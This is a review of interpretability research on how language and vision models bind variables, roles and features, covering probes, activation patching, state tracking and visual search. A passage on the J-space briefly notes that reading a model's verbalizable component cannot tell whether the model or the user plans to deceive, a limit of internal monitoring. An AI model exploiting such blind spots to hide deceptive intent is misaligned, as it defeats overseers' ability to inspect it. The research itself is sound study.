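In a multiple-choice question, the model must choose an option and then find the letter bound to it. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, studied when each step happens in two fairly small models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They used 2,365 school science questions with four options each, labelled A to D. They trained probes to identify the correct option from the vector at the line break after the last option, and from the vectors at the "Answer: (" that followed.

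Normally the third option is C, so a probe that identifies an option's position also identifies its letter. Wong and colleagues separated the two by shuffling the letters while leaving the options in place. In the middle layers, at the line break, the probes could still identify the correct option's position but not its new letter. In late layers, close to the answer, they could identify the letter but not the position. The order was the same in the belief stories, where the model selected the first drink before it retrieved "tea".

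Editing the vectors gives some causal support. At the line break after each option, one direction indicates whether that option is correct. The researchers changed only this direction, so that a wrong option was marked as correct and the right one as wrong. In Llama, this moved the score of the wrong option's letter 75 to 87 per cent of the way to its value when that option really is correct. In Qwen, the figure was 38 to 45 per cent. So the model can bind a letter to whichever option is marked as correct, regardless of what the option says.

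The evidence that the models use an early overall choice is weaker. After the last option, the probes could read the winning option's place, but patching the directions they used there had almost no effect on the answer. The same kind of patch had a large effect at the opening bracket just before the letter. The models may keep the early choice in other directions, or they may make the choice that determines the answer only when they reach the answer.

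### One binding operation or several

Tensor products and synchrony both treat binding as a single operation that works in either direction. In a tensor product, the same matrix can return the filler of a role or the role of a filler. In synchrony, if "Tim" and "tea" fire together, either can lead to the other. Language models don't have this symmetry. A model can use a lexical pointer to answer "What does Tim love?" but needs a reflexive one to answer "Who loves tea?", solely because "Tim" came first in the text.

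The positional and lexical pointers may still be parts of one operation. If the vector at "ale" contains both "first group" and "Ann", a single attention head could compare it with a query that contains both, and one dot product would give the sum of the two matches. The formula fits this idea because it also adds the pointers' contributions, but it describes the model's output scores, not its attention scores. The contributions also don't add up perfectly, since a lexical pointer has more effect when it points to a group near the positional pointer's, and less when it points to one near the reflexive pointer's.

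The reflexive pointer is harder to include in a theory of binding for transformers, because the model has to fetch it from one token before using it to find another. The theory therefore has to specify the sequence of lookups as well as the code at each token. The positional pointer is the closest of the three to a variable in Marcus's sense, but it is also the least precise in the middle of a long list.

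### Neighbour errors and crosstalk

Errors near the correct position look much like the crosstalk that a tensor product would produce if neighbouring positions had similar role vectors. Language models also perform worse with more pairs, as they would if crosstalk caused the errors. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, measured this decline in 12 models with up to 3 billion parameters. OPT-1.3B, for example, lost half its advantage over chance at about 38 pairs.

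With crosstalk, the model reads a mixture of items from the right place, whereas an imprecise pointer makes it read from the wrong place. The patching results for long lists suggest an imprecise pointer, because the wrong answers cluster around whichever position the researchers patched in.

In *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, Gong (2026) tested 15 language models on a task where they read a series of letters and had to report whether each one matched the letter *N* places back. With *N* = 2, the models wrongly reported a match for 79 per cent of non-matching letters that were the same as the letter one or three places back, but for only 4 per cent of other non-matches.

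Gong concludes that other letters interfere with the decision after the model has found the right one. The attention heads most important for the task had attended to the wrong place in only 7 to 16 per cent of the real matches that models missed. Sharpening these heads' attention raised a standard measure of sensitivity by only 0.05, while partly erasing the identity of every letter except the target raised it by 0.60.

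The missed matches resemble crosstalk, but the false matches look different. In more than 90 per cent of them, the heads attended more to a neighbouring position, usually the one with the matching letter. Since these heads attend based on the letter itself, erasing the other letters would also make them less likely to attend to the wrong place, so this experiment can't fully separate interference from a failure to find the target. In 95 per cent of the false matches with *N* = 2, a probe could detect that the matching letter was in the wrong position. The model had the positional information, but the matching letter outweighed it, much as a lexical pointer can override a positional one in a list.

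## Variables that are assigned, reassigned and abstracted

A variable in a program is harder to track than a fact in a list of people and what they love, because the variable's value can change. A program may set *x* to 5, copy *x* into *y* and later set *x* to 7, and *x* has to remain the same variable throughout. Marcus's demand for operations over variables, meaning rules that apply to whatever fills a role, concerns cases like this. A model could meet it either by updating a stored value each time it reads about a change, or by leaving its stored values unchanged and working out the current one when a question arrives.

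### Following a chain of assignments

In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a 12-layer transformer from scratch on short programs. Each program has 16 lines that set a letter to a digit or to another letter, and a final line naming the letter whose value the model must find. Finding the value takes one to four steps. For example, if *w* = *j*, *j* = *k* and *k* = 2, then *w* is 2 after three steps. The other lines are distractors. Some form separate chains and others branch off the correct chain, as *b* = *j* would here, so picking the digit at the end of the longest chain doesn't work.

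The model learned in three phases. By step 800 it had learned only that answers are digits, and got about 12 per cent right. Accuracy then jumped to 56 per cent because the model began to answer with the digit in the second line if there was one, and otherwise with the digit in the first line. This shortcut often works because long chains tend to start near the top of a program. Much later in training, accuracy rose again and ended above 99.9 per cent on new programs.

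To find the mechanism behind the last rise, Wu and colleagues used activation patching, with vectors from a second run in which the chain started from a different digit. In one of their programs, the relevant lines are *b* = 8, *q* = *b* and *z* = *q*, followed by a question about *z*. In programs like this, when the shortcut doesn't apply, the 8 moves roughly as follows:

1. Up to about layer 6, the value is at the token "8" in *b* = 8.
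2. In layers 7 and 8, it is at the token "b" in *q* = *b*.
3. Around layer 8, it reaches the token "q" in *z* = *q*.
4. By layer 10 it is at "z" in the question, and heads in layer 11 pass it to the final colon, where the model gives its answer.

Because of causal masking, the vectors in the first three steps can't depend on the question, so the model works out *q* and *z* as it reads, before it reaches the question of which letter to report. But in four-step programs, the signal vanished after the second line of the chain, so it is less clear how the model completes those.

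Names and values also occupy separate parts of a vector. Wu and colleagues found ten directions that identify the digit and 26 that identify the letter. Swapping only the digit directions between two programs had the intended effect 92 per cent of the time, and swapping only the letter directions 87 per cent. One attention head takes part in both the second and third steps of a chain, which suggests that the model applies the same operation to different variables.

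That is much of what Marcus asked for, but the model kept the shortcut from the second phase. When the answer is in the first line of a multi-step program, the first layer of the fully trained model still copies it directly to the final colon. A rule over variables would not depend on the line number. The experiment also does not show whether the model could handle a new symbol, because all 26 letters and ten digits were common in training.

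### Putting, removing and moving

Pretrained language models seem to handle changes differently. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* used texts that list the contents of seven boxes and then describe changes to them, with sentences such as "Put the watch into Box 1", "Remove the jar from Box 2" and "Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1". The model then completes a sentence such as "Box 1 contains the". Most of the experiments used CodeLlama-13B, and others used Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-2-2B.

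If a model kept an updated record of all the boxes, a probe might recover the whole record from the last token. In CodeLlama, probes that predicted which box held each object were right less than 30 per cent of the time for objects in the text, with chance at about 12 per cent. Probes that predicted only whether an object was in the box in question were right almost 90 per cent of the time, with chance at 50. The model also doesn't appear to work through the changes in order from layer to layer, since the box's earlier contents were no easier to detect in earlier layers. The researchers conclude that the model collects the relevant facts in parallel once the question is clear. All these probes were linear, though, so they could have missed a full record.

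The model handles removal by marking the removed object itself, regardless of which box it was in. In a sentence like "Remove the jar from Box 2", probes could detect a "removed" tag at both the object and the box number, but the model listed the jar again only when the experimenters erased the tag at "jar". In the original texts each object occurs in only one box, so ignoring the box causes no errors. The researchers predicted that the model would fail where the box matters, and wrote three kinds of text to test this. The table shows how often each model left out an object it should have named.

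| Text | Question | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3. Remove the hat from Box 0. | Box 3 | 84% | 49% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 both hold a pill. Remove the pill from Box 0. | Box 3 | 56% | 27% |
| Remove the peach from Box 1. Put the peach in Box 0. | Box 0 | 62% | 1% |

Erasing the tag restored the missing object in 59 to 74 per cent of failures on the first two kinds of text. For CodeLlama on the third kind, the figure was only 24 per cent, probably because the model also has to determine which of the two instructions came last.

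"Remove *x* from *y*" is an operation over two variables. The tag works for many different objects, so the models treat *x* somewhat like a variable, but they often ignore *y*. Llama-3.1-70B ignores *y* less often and almost never makes the mistake with the peach.

### Swapping the pointer instead of the contents

Oh and Demberg studied one kind of change, the swap, in more detail. In their example, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. The contents of Box R and Box S are then swapped, and the model has to say what Box R contains. Oh and Demberg compared two hypotheses. The first is that the model rewrites its record at the swap, so that Box R becomes bound to the sock. The second, which they call retrieval-conditioned rebinding, is that the original bindings stay in place and the model changes only which one it looks up.

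Under the second hypothesis, the original pairs have binding tags 0, 1 and 2. Swapping boxes *i* and *j* defines a function *ρ* with *ρ*(*i*) = *j*, *ρ*(*j*) = *i* and *ρ*(*k*) = *k* for every other box. To answer a question about box *k*, the model retrieves the object with tag *ρ*(*k*). Box R has tag 0 and *ρ*(0) = 1, so the model retrieves the object with tag 1, which is still the sock.

Activation patching in Gemma-2-9B supported this account. Information about the sock went directly from the sock's first mention to the answer, while information about the two boxes passed through the swap sentence. If the model had rewritten the binding at the swap, information about the sock should have passed through that sentence too. Patching the full stop after the swap also had less effect than patching the colon where the model answers. Results were similar with more boxes and a second, irrelevant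 swap.

Oh and Demberg then looked for the attention heads responsible. When they replaced the outputs of all but 38 of Gemma-2-9B's 672 heads with average outputs, the model still chose the right object 89 per cent of the time. The full model scored 100 per cent, and keeping 38 random heads instead gave 34 per cent. In Gemma-3-12B and two Llama models, small sets of heads scored between 71 and 91 per cent.

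One group of heads in this circuit seems to select the address. The experimenters copied the group's attention pattern from a prompt in which the answer had tag 0. This raised the score of the rabbit, which has tag 0 in the original prompt, by 6.79. As a control, they copied the pattern from a prompt with the same tags but an egg in place of the sock, and the egg's score rose by only 0.26. So these heads determine which address the model retrieves from, but carry little information about the object stored there.

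In Gemma-2-9B, changing either the tag in these heads' queries or the tags in their keys made the heads attend to the wrong object. Changing both together had almost no effect, as one would expect if the heads compare tags. In the Llama models, the two changes did not cancel out, so the evidence that the heads compare tags is weaker there.

The function *ρ* applies to tags and is the same whether the objects are rabbits or socks, so a model that uses it is performing an operation over variables. It resembles the rules in Shastri and Ajjanagadde's SHRUTI, which pass a tag from one role to another regardless of its filler. But the evidence comes from tests with one-letter box names, single-token objects and mostly a single swap. A program has to apply such functions one after another, which this circuit has not been shown to do.

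### A record that the model mostly uses as an address

These studies measured which information a model uses, but a model might store more than it uses. Wu and Shomali (2026), in *Written as a Record, Read as an Address*, tested this by separating storage from retrieval. Their models first read a whole text about boxes as usual. Then, for the question, they hid the keys and values of every line except the operation, which names no objects (for example, "Swap the contents of Box F and Box B").

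On its own, each of three models named the right object in at most 6 per cent of cases. Wu and Shomali then trained a small set of extra weights that were active only while the model answered. With these weights, the models were right in 75 to 100 per cent of cases. The training didn't change how the models read the text, so the information must already have been in the keys and values at the swap line. Wu and Shomali can't tell whether the extra weights look up a finished result or calculate it from what is stored there.

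Without the extra weights, a model uses the same line mainly to find which other line to read. In one program *a* = 14, *b* = 18, *c* = 20 and *d* = 11, and the last line sets *a* to *b* + 1, which gives 19. The experimenters replaced the keys and values of that last line with those from a program with the same numbers but the last line *a* = *c* + 1. Llama-3.1-8B then answered 21 in 64 per cent of cases, up from under 1 per cent. When they also hid the line *c* = 20, it never answered 21. The replaced keys and values had directed the model to the line *c* = 20, where it read the value again.

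Pretrained models mostly reconstruct a variable's current value when asked for it, although they also leave a usable record at the point where the value changes. Grant et al. (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, prove that transformers with too few attention layers can't rely on a running state in their number tasks, so they have to reconstruct the value. In the same study, recurrent networks, which pass a state from each step to the next, developed variables for the number. Wu, Geiger and Millière's small transformer did pass values forward as it read, but it was trained only to follow assignments.

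### When old values win

Reconstruction is prone to error because every old value stays in the text and competes with the current one. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) had models read repeated reassignments of one variable and report its latest value. Of Qwen2.5-7B's 333 errors, 331 were earlier values of the same variable, so the model had kept track of the variable but chosen an outdated value. It was almost perfect on texts of the same length without reassignments.

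Qwen usually still represented the current value when it answered with an old one. In a related test with conversations about changing preferences, a linear probe at the answer position gave the current value an average probability of 85 per cent in these errors. The share of attention going to old values was also 19 percentage points higher in errors than in correct answers.

Guo and colleagues explain this with a one-layer model in which several old values together receive more attention than the current one. If the current assignment scores 2 points higher than each of ten old ones, softmax gives it only 42 per cent of the weight, and the old ones share the other 58 per cent.

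Stronger models can handle many more reassignments. GPT-5 and a Gemini model each answered all 36 questions correctly when 256 old values came before the current one. Changes that depend on one another remained difficult. In logs with 2,048 operations that moved items among 16 slots, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly, while Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18 correctly and ran out of space on nine more. Both models answered all 40 correctly when they were given the final contents of the slots directly.

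*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) helps to explain the difference by sorting changes into four levels of difficulty.

| Level | Example | What determines the current value |
|---|---|---|
| Set once | *x* = 4 | The only assignment |
| Replace | *x* = 4, later *x* = 2 | The latest assignment |
| Update from itself | *x* = *x* + 5 | All changes to *x* |
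| Update from others | swap *x* and *y* | All changes to any linked variable, in order |

The first two levels require only a lookup, and a range of Gemini, Claude and GPT models did well on them. On the other two, accuracy fell sharply as the sequences grew longer, to nearly zero on the hardest problems. Small transformers trained directly on the fourth level failed to learn it even at the lengths they were trained on. If a conjecture in complexity theory is true, no fixed-depth transformer can solve every fourth-level problem at all lengths in a single pass without writing out intermediate steps.

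This counts against the models on Marcus's terms, because a rule such as "swap *x* and *y*" should work as well the thousandth time as the first. But a limit on how many times a model can apply an operation is little evidence about whether a single application uses variables.

### Turning tokens into variables

In programs and box stories, the text supplies names for the variables. In other tasks the model has to find the variables for itself. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave models two examples of a pattern made of random tokens, followed by an incomplete third:

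- iac ilege iac
- ptest yi ptest
- ks ixe

The rule here is ABA, so the answer is "ks". Under the rule ABB, it would be "ixe". This is close to the task that Marcus gave infants. Llama-3.1-70B got 95 per cent right, and Yang and colleagues identified three kinds of attention heads that do the work:

1. Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, compare the third token of an example with the two before it. At the second "iac", they find a match in first place and pass on that position, with little information about the token itself. The result acts as the variable A.
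2. Symbolic induction heads, in middle layers, work at the end of the incomplete example. They attend to the third tokens of the earlier examples and predict that an A comes next.
3. Retrieval heads, in late layers, use A as a pointer to the first token of the incomplete example and fetch "ks".

The main evidence comes from patching between two prompts that share their tokens and their answer but follow different rules. The second prompt, "ilege iac iac", "yi ptest ptest", "ixe ks", follows ABB, so its answer is also "ks". Copying head outputs from this prompt into the first one should make no difference if the heads carry tokens. If they carry variables, the copying should move the model towards B, which is "ixe" in the first prompt and the wrong answer in both. Patching early heads at the third tokens had this effect, and so did patching middle-layer heads at the end of the prompt. To find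 the retrieval heads, the researchers kept the rule the same and swapped "ks" and "ixe". Patching certain late heads then changed which token the model favoured.

The model also needs these heads to answer correctly. Removing the highest-scoring heads of any of the three kinds quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. The researchers had to remove nearly all of the low-scoring heads in the same layers to have the same effect. Nine models from the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families had all three kinds of head. Four GPT-2 models, which were bad at the task, showed no robust sign of the first kind.

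This mechanism is closer to what Marcus described than any other found in pretrained models. Because the tokens are random, the model cannot rely on associations between them. A classifier trained to tell ABA from ABB using one set of tokens was over 98 per cent accurate on entirely different tokens, so part of the code for the rule does not depend on the fillers. But the outputs of the first two kinds of head still carry some information about the specific tokens, which would not happen in an exact symbol system. The heads are also partly specialised. The same three stages appeared when models solved analogies between letter strings or words, but for words, a head's importance for one relation poorly predicted its importance for another.

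Li and Webb trained small transformers on the same two rules to find out when such variables emerge. They edited the third token's vector by subtracting the average vector for A and adding the average for B, then counted how often the model switched to the other rule's answer. The model never switched with a vocabulary of 50 tokens, but nearly always did with 500 or more. With 100 tokens and two rules, it solved the task but switched only 5 per cent of the time, so it must have mostly used some other method. Training on ten rules instead of two raised the switching rate to 95 per cent.

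In a version of Hadley's strictest test, half the tokens appeared only as A during training and half only as B, and the test swapped these roles. Models with a vocabulary of 100 failed, while models with much larger vocabularies succeeded. The number of fillers in the training data can therefore affect whether a network learns a rule over variables or patterns specific to particular tokens.

Li and Webb's models reproduced only the first of the three kinds of head. The models kept the two tokens of the incomplete example in separate subspaces and rotated these subspaces according to the rule so that the right token reached the output, rather than predicting a variable and then retrieving its value. Li and Webb suspect that the other two kinds of head need a greater variety of rules and more uncertainty about which rule applies, but they have not tested this.

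## Several entities in one vector

Binding tags work when each token's vector holds one item, because their positions keep the items separate. Representing two entities in a single vector is harder. After "Alice is tall. Bob is short.", the vector at the last full stop may contain both names and both heights. Adding a tag to each item no longer helps, because the sum would be the same if Alice and Bob swapped heights. The model needs another method, such as multiplying roles by fillers, or using separate directions for "tall" applied to Alice and "tall" applied to Bob.

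A single vector has enough room for several entities. According to *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025), a vector of 2,048 numbers with 16 bits each could in theory encode about 1,931 tokens, and language models can reproduce up to 1,568 tokens from a single input vector. But the researchers optimised these vectors directly, whereas a model that reads a text has to produce its vectors with fixed weights, in a form that later layers can use.

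### A current slot and a prior slot

In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) studied how the open-weight model Qwen3-32B represents several characters. They prepared 10,000 prompts, each describing eight characters in four sentences apiece. Each description implied one of 15 traits, such as patience or ambition. They recorded the model's vector from one of the middle layers at every full stop.

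An ordinary probe has one set of weights per trait, so it can miss a trait that the model represents differently once the text has moved on to someone else. Bogdan and Lindsey therefore trained a probe with four sets of weights, which they call slots, and a router for each character. At every full stop, the probe predicts the trait of each character described up to that point:

1. Each slot gives every trait a score, which is a weighted sum of the vector's entries.
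2. The character's router calculates four more weighted sums from the same vector, and softmax turns them into shares that add up to one.
3. The probe multiplies each slot's scores by that slot's share, adds up the results and turns them into probabilities with another softmax.

All characters use the same four slots, and training doesn't specify what each slot is for. One slot still came to specialise in the character being described, and another in the previous character. For example, if Bob's description follows Alice's, then at the full stops in Bob's description, his router selects the current-entity slot and Alice's selects the prior-entity slot.

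The probe identified the current character's trait almost perfectly and did well on the previous character's. It did worse on characters further back, except for the first one in the text. Over all characters and positions, its accuracy was 30 per cent with one slot, 47 per cent with two and 56 per cent with four, compared with about 7 per cent for guessing.

The weights of the current and prior slots were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.11. The model therefore has largely separate directions for "the current character is patient" and "the previous character is patient", so one vector can contain both without confusion. Bogdan and Lindsey found the same two slots in conversations where the user and the model took turns describing characters, and neither slot belonged permanently to either speaker.

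### Which questions the prior slot can answer

To find out whether the model uses the prior slot, Bogdan and Lindsey gave it lists of six characters with one trait each. In one list, Alice, who is tall, is followed by Bob, who is cool, Carol, who is funny, and David, who is brave. Alice's height is in the current slot at her own tokens and in the prior slot at Bob's. The table shows the results of changing the information in the prior slot.

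| Question | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|
| Who came after Alice? | Clear |
| Do any neighbouring characters have opposite traits? | Clear |
| Is anyone tall? | Almost none |
| What is the tall character's name? | None |

For the question about order, they made a second list with Alice and Carol swapped, so that David came after Alice. Copying only the vectors at Bob's and David's sentences from this list into the run on the original list moved the model's answer from Bob towards David. Replacing the keys had more effect than replacing the values, which suggests that attention finds the next character by matching a token marked "the previous character is Alice".

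The question about opposites requires the model to compare two characters. At the token "cool" in Bob's sentence, the researchers subtracted the direction for "the previous character is tall" and added the one for "the previous character is uncool". This made the model more likely to report a conflict, but only when they changed the input to the part of the layer that processes each token separately, not when they changed the keys and values. So the model apparently makes the comparison at that token, where both traits are in the same vector.

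The last two questions in the table concern only one character, and the model answers them from that character's own tokens. In one test, Alice was funny in the first list and tall in the second. Copying the vectors at Alice's tokens from the second list into the first made the model more likely to answer that someone was tall. Copying the vectors at Bob's tokens had almost no effect, although a probe could have read Alice's height from them.

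### Two facts that end on the same word

The model might still be able to recall facts from a shared vector if it had no easier way. Bogdan and Lindsey tested this with sentences such as "Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares, and Alice consumes drinks." They then asked the model, for example, what Bob prepares.

Because of causal masking, the vectors at "prepares" and "consumes" can't contain the word "food", which comes later. "Food" is the first token at which the model can complete either fact, and it completes both there. The model has to record who goes with which verb, because "food" and "drinks" each go with the same two names and the same two verbs, so a list of features would not be enough.

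A model that stored one fact for each object and guessed the rest would get 75 per cent right. Qwen3-32B scored barely above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Much larger open-weight models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.3-70B, often answered wrongly, and GPT-4o also did poorly. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded most consistently. Nobody seems to have published results on these sentences for the models that have since replaced them.

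Most models were nearly perfect when each fact had its own sentence, as in "Alice prepares food. Bob consumes food." They also did much better on "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", where each name comes after the object and can hold one complete fact. This supports Bogdan and Lindsey's view that the difficulty comes from putting two bindings on one token. But the difficult sentences are probably also rarer in ordinary text than either alternative, so less training on them could explain some of the gap.

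It is not known how the successful models do it. Bogdan and Lindsey suggest three possibilities:

- The vector at "food" contains a conjunctive code, with one direction for "Alice prepares" and another for "Bob consumes".
- The vector has two slots, with "Alice" and "prepares" in one and "Bob" and "consumes" in the other.
- The model puts one fact on "food" and the other on the next token, such as the full stop.

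A model could also use pointers to avoid the problem. The vector at the first "prepares" could contain "Alice" and "first sentence", and the vector at "food" could contain only "first sentence". To find what Alice prepares, the model would find the "prepares" vector that contains "Alice", retrieve the sentence number and use it to find "food". No vector would need to hold two facts, so a correct answer is not evidence that a model has bound two pairs within one vector.

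The test also required an immediate answer. A model that can reason in writing could first split the sentence into two, each with its own object.

### Slots as roles

The slots look like a simple tensor product representation (TPR), with "current" and "previous" as roles and traits as fillers. The probe's success with the previous character fits this, since unbinding is a linear operation. Crosstalk could explain the probe's lower accuracy for earlier characters, but the model may instead keep little information about them in later vectors, since attention can retrieve that information from the characters' own tokens.

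A TPR guarantees that some linear operation can recover each filler, but not that the model's later layers perform that operation. Qwen3-32B can use the prior slot to work out who came next but not to report who is tall, so its failure at recall doesn't rule out a TPR. The failure does limit how much a TPR would explain, because Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted to know why a mind that can use a constituent in one role can also use it in another, and the model can't do that for these questions.

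The similarities between traits are harder to reconcile with a plain TPR. If both slots used the same filler vectors, two traits that are similar in one slot should be about equally similar in the other. Bogdan and Lindsey measured the similarity of every pair of traits within each slot, and the correlation between the two slots was only 0.34. This isn't conclusive, because they used the probe's weights rather than the model's own vectors, and because the linear map in a transformed TPR can distort similarities.

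The evidence for shared fillers is better within a single sentence. Zhang and McCoy's probes for the subject and the object worked well even though both used the same set of noun vectors. The model may represent a noun more consistently across the roles in a sentence than it represents a trait across characters.

Separate slots also partly solve Jackendoff's problem of two. With a different direction for "tall" in each slot, one vector can represent two tall people. But the network then has to treat both directions as the same word, and Qwen3-32B does this only partly. It can compare a trait in one slot with its opposite in the other, but when asked whether anyone is tall, it detects only the "tall" in the current slot. A more direct test would give two neighbouring characters the same trait and then change it for only one of them.

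Steele and colleagues studied a related case, using texts in which one thing has two colours. When a text gave a cup one colour in reality and another in a painting, and then mentioned the cup again, probes could decode both colours from the vector at that last mention. Unlike with the prior slot, the model could report either colour, depending on the question. But the colours became harder to decode as the distance from the original sentences grew, and the researchers think the model retrieves the colour again when needed. If so, this is another case in which the model can answer without relying on a vector that stores both values.

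### Roles in the part a model can put into words

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) identified a small part of a model's vectors that largely determines what the model can report about its own processing. For each word or word piece in the vocabulary, they calculated the direction that, averaged over many texts, most directly makes the model more likely to produce that word or piece, immediately or later. They use the term "J-space component" for the part of a vector that a few of these directions can reproduce. This component accounts for no more than 10 per cent of the variation in the vectors.

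Reading this component gives a list of words, such as "spider", "legs" and "eight", but not how they are related. Gurnee and colleagues left open whether the model adds structure that the list doesn't show. This matters for monitoring models this way, because "the model plans to deceive the user" and "the user plans to deceive the model" would produce the same list.

*A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the J-space component records who does what to whom. The experiment used 2,400 sentences about three pairs of people, such as a doctor and a nurse. Each person appeared as both agent and patient, and in both first and second place, so word order alone did not reveal the role. A probe predicted from the vector at the end of the sentence whether, for example, the doctor was the agent or the patient. The table shows the probe's accuracy, with chance at 50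 per cent.

| Part of the vector | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | 98.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| Everything except the J-space component | 98.4% | 94.9% | 97.4% |
| Random directions, same number as for J-space | 64.3% | 58.9% | 59.0% |
| J-space component | 58.7% | 57.3% | 57.4% |

The whole vector contains the roles, but its J-space component has less information about them than an equally large random sample of directions. Nonlinear probes gave the same ranking.

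A linear probe on the whole vector can recover the roles from a token that comes after both people, as a TPR predicts. A conjunctive code would allow this too. The probe also needs to detect only one binding, because if the doctor is the agent, the nurse must be the patient.

When Dawlah and colleagues trained the probe on two pairs of people and tested it on the third, its accuracy at the end of the sentence was 28 per cent, even with the whole vector. They attribute this to the way they set up the probe, but even if the vector were a TPR, we would not expect the probe to succeed. Training it to distinguish "the doctor is the agent" from "the nurse is the agent" does not determine whether it should treat a driver like the doctor or like the nurse. This ambiguity disappears at a person's own token, because the vector there already identifies that person, and accuracy on the new pair was between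 59 and 64 per cent.

That is weak evidence for a general code for roles, and earlier work found even less. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found little information about agents and patients in the hidden units of four language models, although some attention heads clearly distinguished the two. A better test of unbinding would have a probe identify the agent from many possible people, including some it had not seen as agents in training.

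### Pushing and removing the J-space

Dawlah and colleagues also tried to change the roles. For each person, they calculated the direction that makes the model more likely to name that person as the agent, then pushed the vector at one token in that direction or the opposite one. A push that only makes the word "doctor" a more likely answer should have the same effect whether the doctor is the agent or the patient. A push that changes the binding should have more effect when it contradicts the sentence, narrowing the gap between the model's answers to the two kinds of sentence.

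In both Gemma models, the pushes moved the answers in the intended direction, but they didn't narrow this gap any more than pushes calculated for someone who wasn't in the sentence, such as a chef. In Qwen, the pushes didn't reliably steer the answers.

This is only weak evidence that the J-space plays no part in binding, because a check on the editing method failed. Swapping the J-space directions for two words, such as "doctor" and "nurse", should have made the model more likely to answer with the other word, but it had almost no effect in any of the three models. Gurnee and colleagues had changed models' answers with such swaps, but they swapped the directions at every token, whereas Dawlah and colleagues edited one token in one layer.

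In the last experiment, Dawlah and colleagues removed the ten most active J-space directions from the vector at one token. They compared how this affected answers to questions about roles and to questions about which person matched a professional description. As a control, they removed ten random directions instead.

Only Gemma-3-27B-IT showed damage specific to roles. Editing the vector at the person's own token reduced accuracy on role questions from 99 to 74 per cent, while accuracy on the other questions stayed at 92 per cent. Removing random directions did almost no damage, and neither did removing J-space directions at the end of the sentence. The result held with three versions of the method for finding these directions. In Gemma-3-12B, role accuracy fell from 88 to 74 per cent, but accuracy on the other questions fell too. Qwen was hardly affected. Gemma-3-27B-IT was the only instruction-tuned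 model of the three and is larger than the other Gemma model, so either difference could explain the result.

The damage could occur even if the J-space doesn't store the binding. Grammatical terms, including "Passive", were among the most active words in Gemma-3-27B-IT's J-space. To work out who treated whom in "The doctor was treated by the nurse", the model needs the information that the sentence is passive. Removing that information could cause it to choose the wrong person, even if it stores the roles elsewhere. In that case, the errors should be concentrated in passive sentences, which Dawlah and colleagues could check by scoring active and passive sentences separately.

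## Binding objects and features in vision models

An image is not already divided into objects the way a sentence is divided into words. A vision transformer uses patches of the image as tokens, and these patches form a grid that does not follow the boundaries of objects. One car may cover a hundred patches and share some of them with the road. In a vision language model, which answers questions about images, the patch vectors enter a language model along with the words of the question. Such a model has to group the patches that belong to one object and avoid mixing up the features of different objects, a mistake people make when they see illusory conjunctions.

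### Errors that follow shared features

In *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024) tested whether models mistakenly combine features of different objects. They asked four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to list the colour and shape of every object in scenes of 8 to 15 objects. For each scene they counted the "feature triplets", sets of three objects in which one pair shares a feature and another pair shares a different one. For example, a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle form a triplet. A model might falsely report a yellow X because both of its features are in the scene. A scene in which every object has a unique colour and a unique shape has no triplets.

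The models made more errors in scenes with more triplets, as they would if they were mispairing features, but the design does not fully rule out other causes. The researchers varied the number of triplets by changing how many colours and shapes a scene used, so scenes with many triplets also had more objects that looked alike. The error score also counted every difference from the correct list, including objects a model left out.

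Campbell and colleagues found a similar pattern in visual search. When the target had a unique colour, the models always detected it, even among 50 other objects. When it was a green L among red Ls and green Ts, accuracy was about 90 per cent with five objects and fell steeply as more were added. Counting became unreliable beyond about five objects, and was worst when all the objects looked the same. Mispaired colours and shapes can't explain that, because swapping features between identical objects changes nothing. The models must have had trouble representing the objects as separate, which is closer to Jackendoff's problem of two.

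Newer models do much better on these simple displays. In *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, Wick (2026) had models look for a red T among 31 red Ls and black Ts. GPT-4o performed at chance, with 50 per cent accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were right 98 per cent of the time. When the target was present, GPT-5.5 used about five more reasoning tokens for each extra letter, much as people take longer to search a larger display. Claude Opus 4.8 was just as accurate with a median of about five tokens in total, so a long written search isn't always necessary. Counting has improved too. *Give the Model a Finger* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.7 Flash can count exactly up to about 150 dots, though it used some 3,000 hidden reasoning tokens at that number.

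Photographs are still difficult for multimodal models. In *What do MLLMs know about 'Waldo'?* (2026), GPT-5, the best model tested, correctly answered 52.8 per cent of the questions about objects' attributes in real images. Always giving the most common answer would score 34.3 per cent, and people got nearly all the questions right.

Low scores like these are not necessarily caused by binding failures. In *Human-Like Attention?*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2026) compared 1,250 people with three small models on displays of up to 256 items. The conditions that were hard for people were mostly hard for the models too, and their error rates had a correlation of 0.82. But in the largest displays, the models also missed about half the targets when the target differed from the other items only in having no texture. Finding such a target depends on a single feature, so it doesn't require binding.

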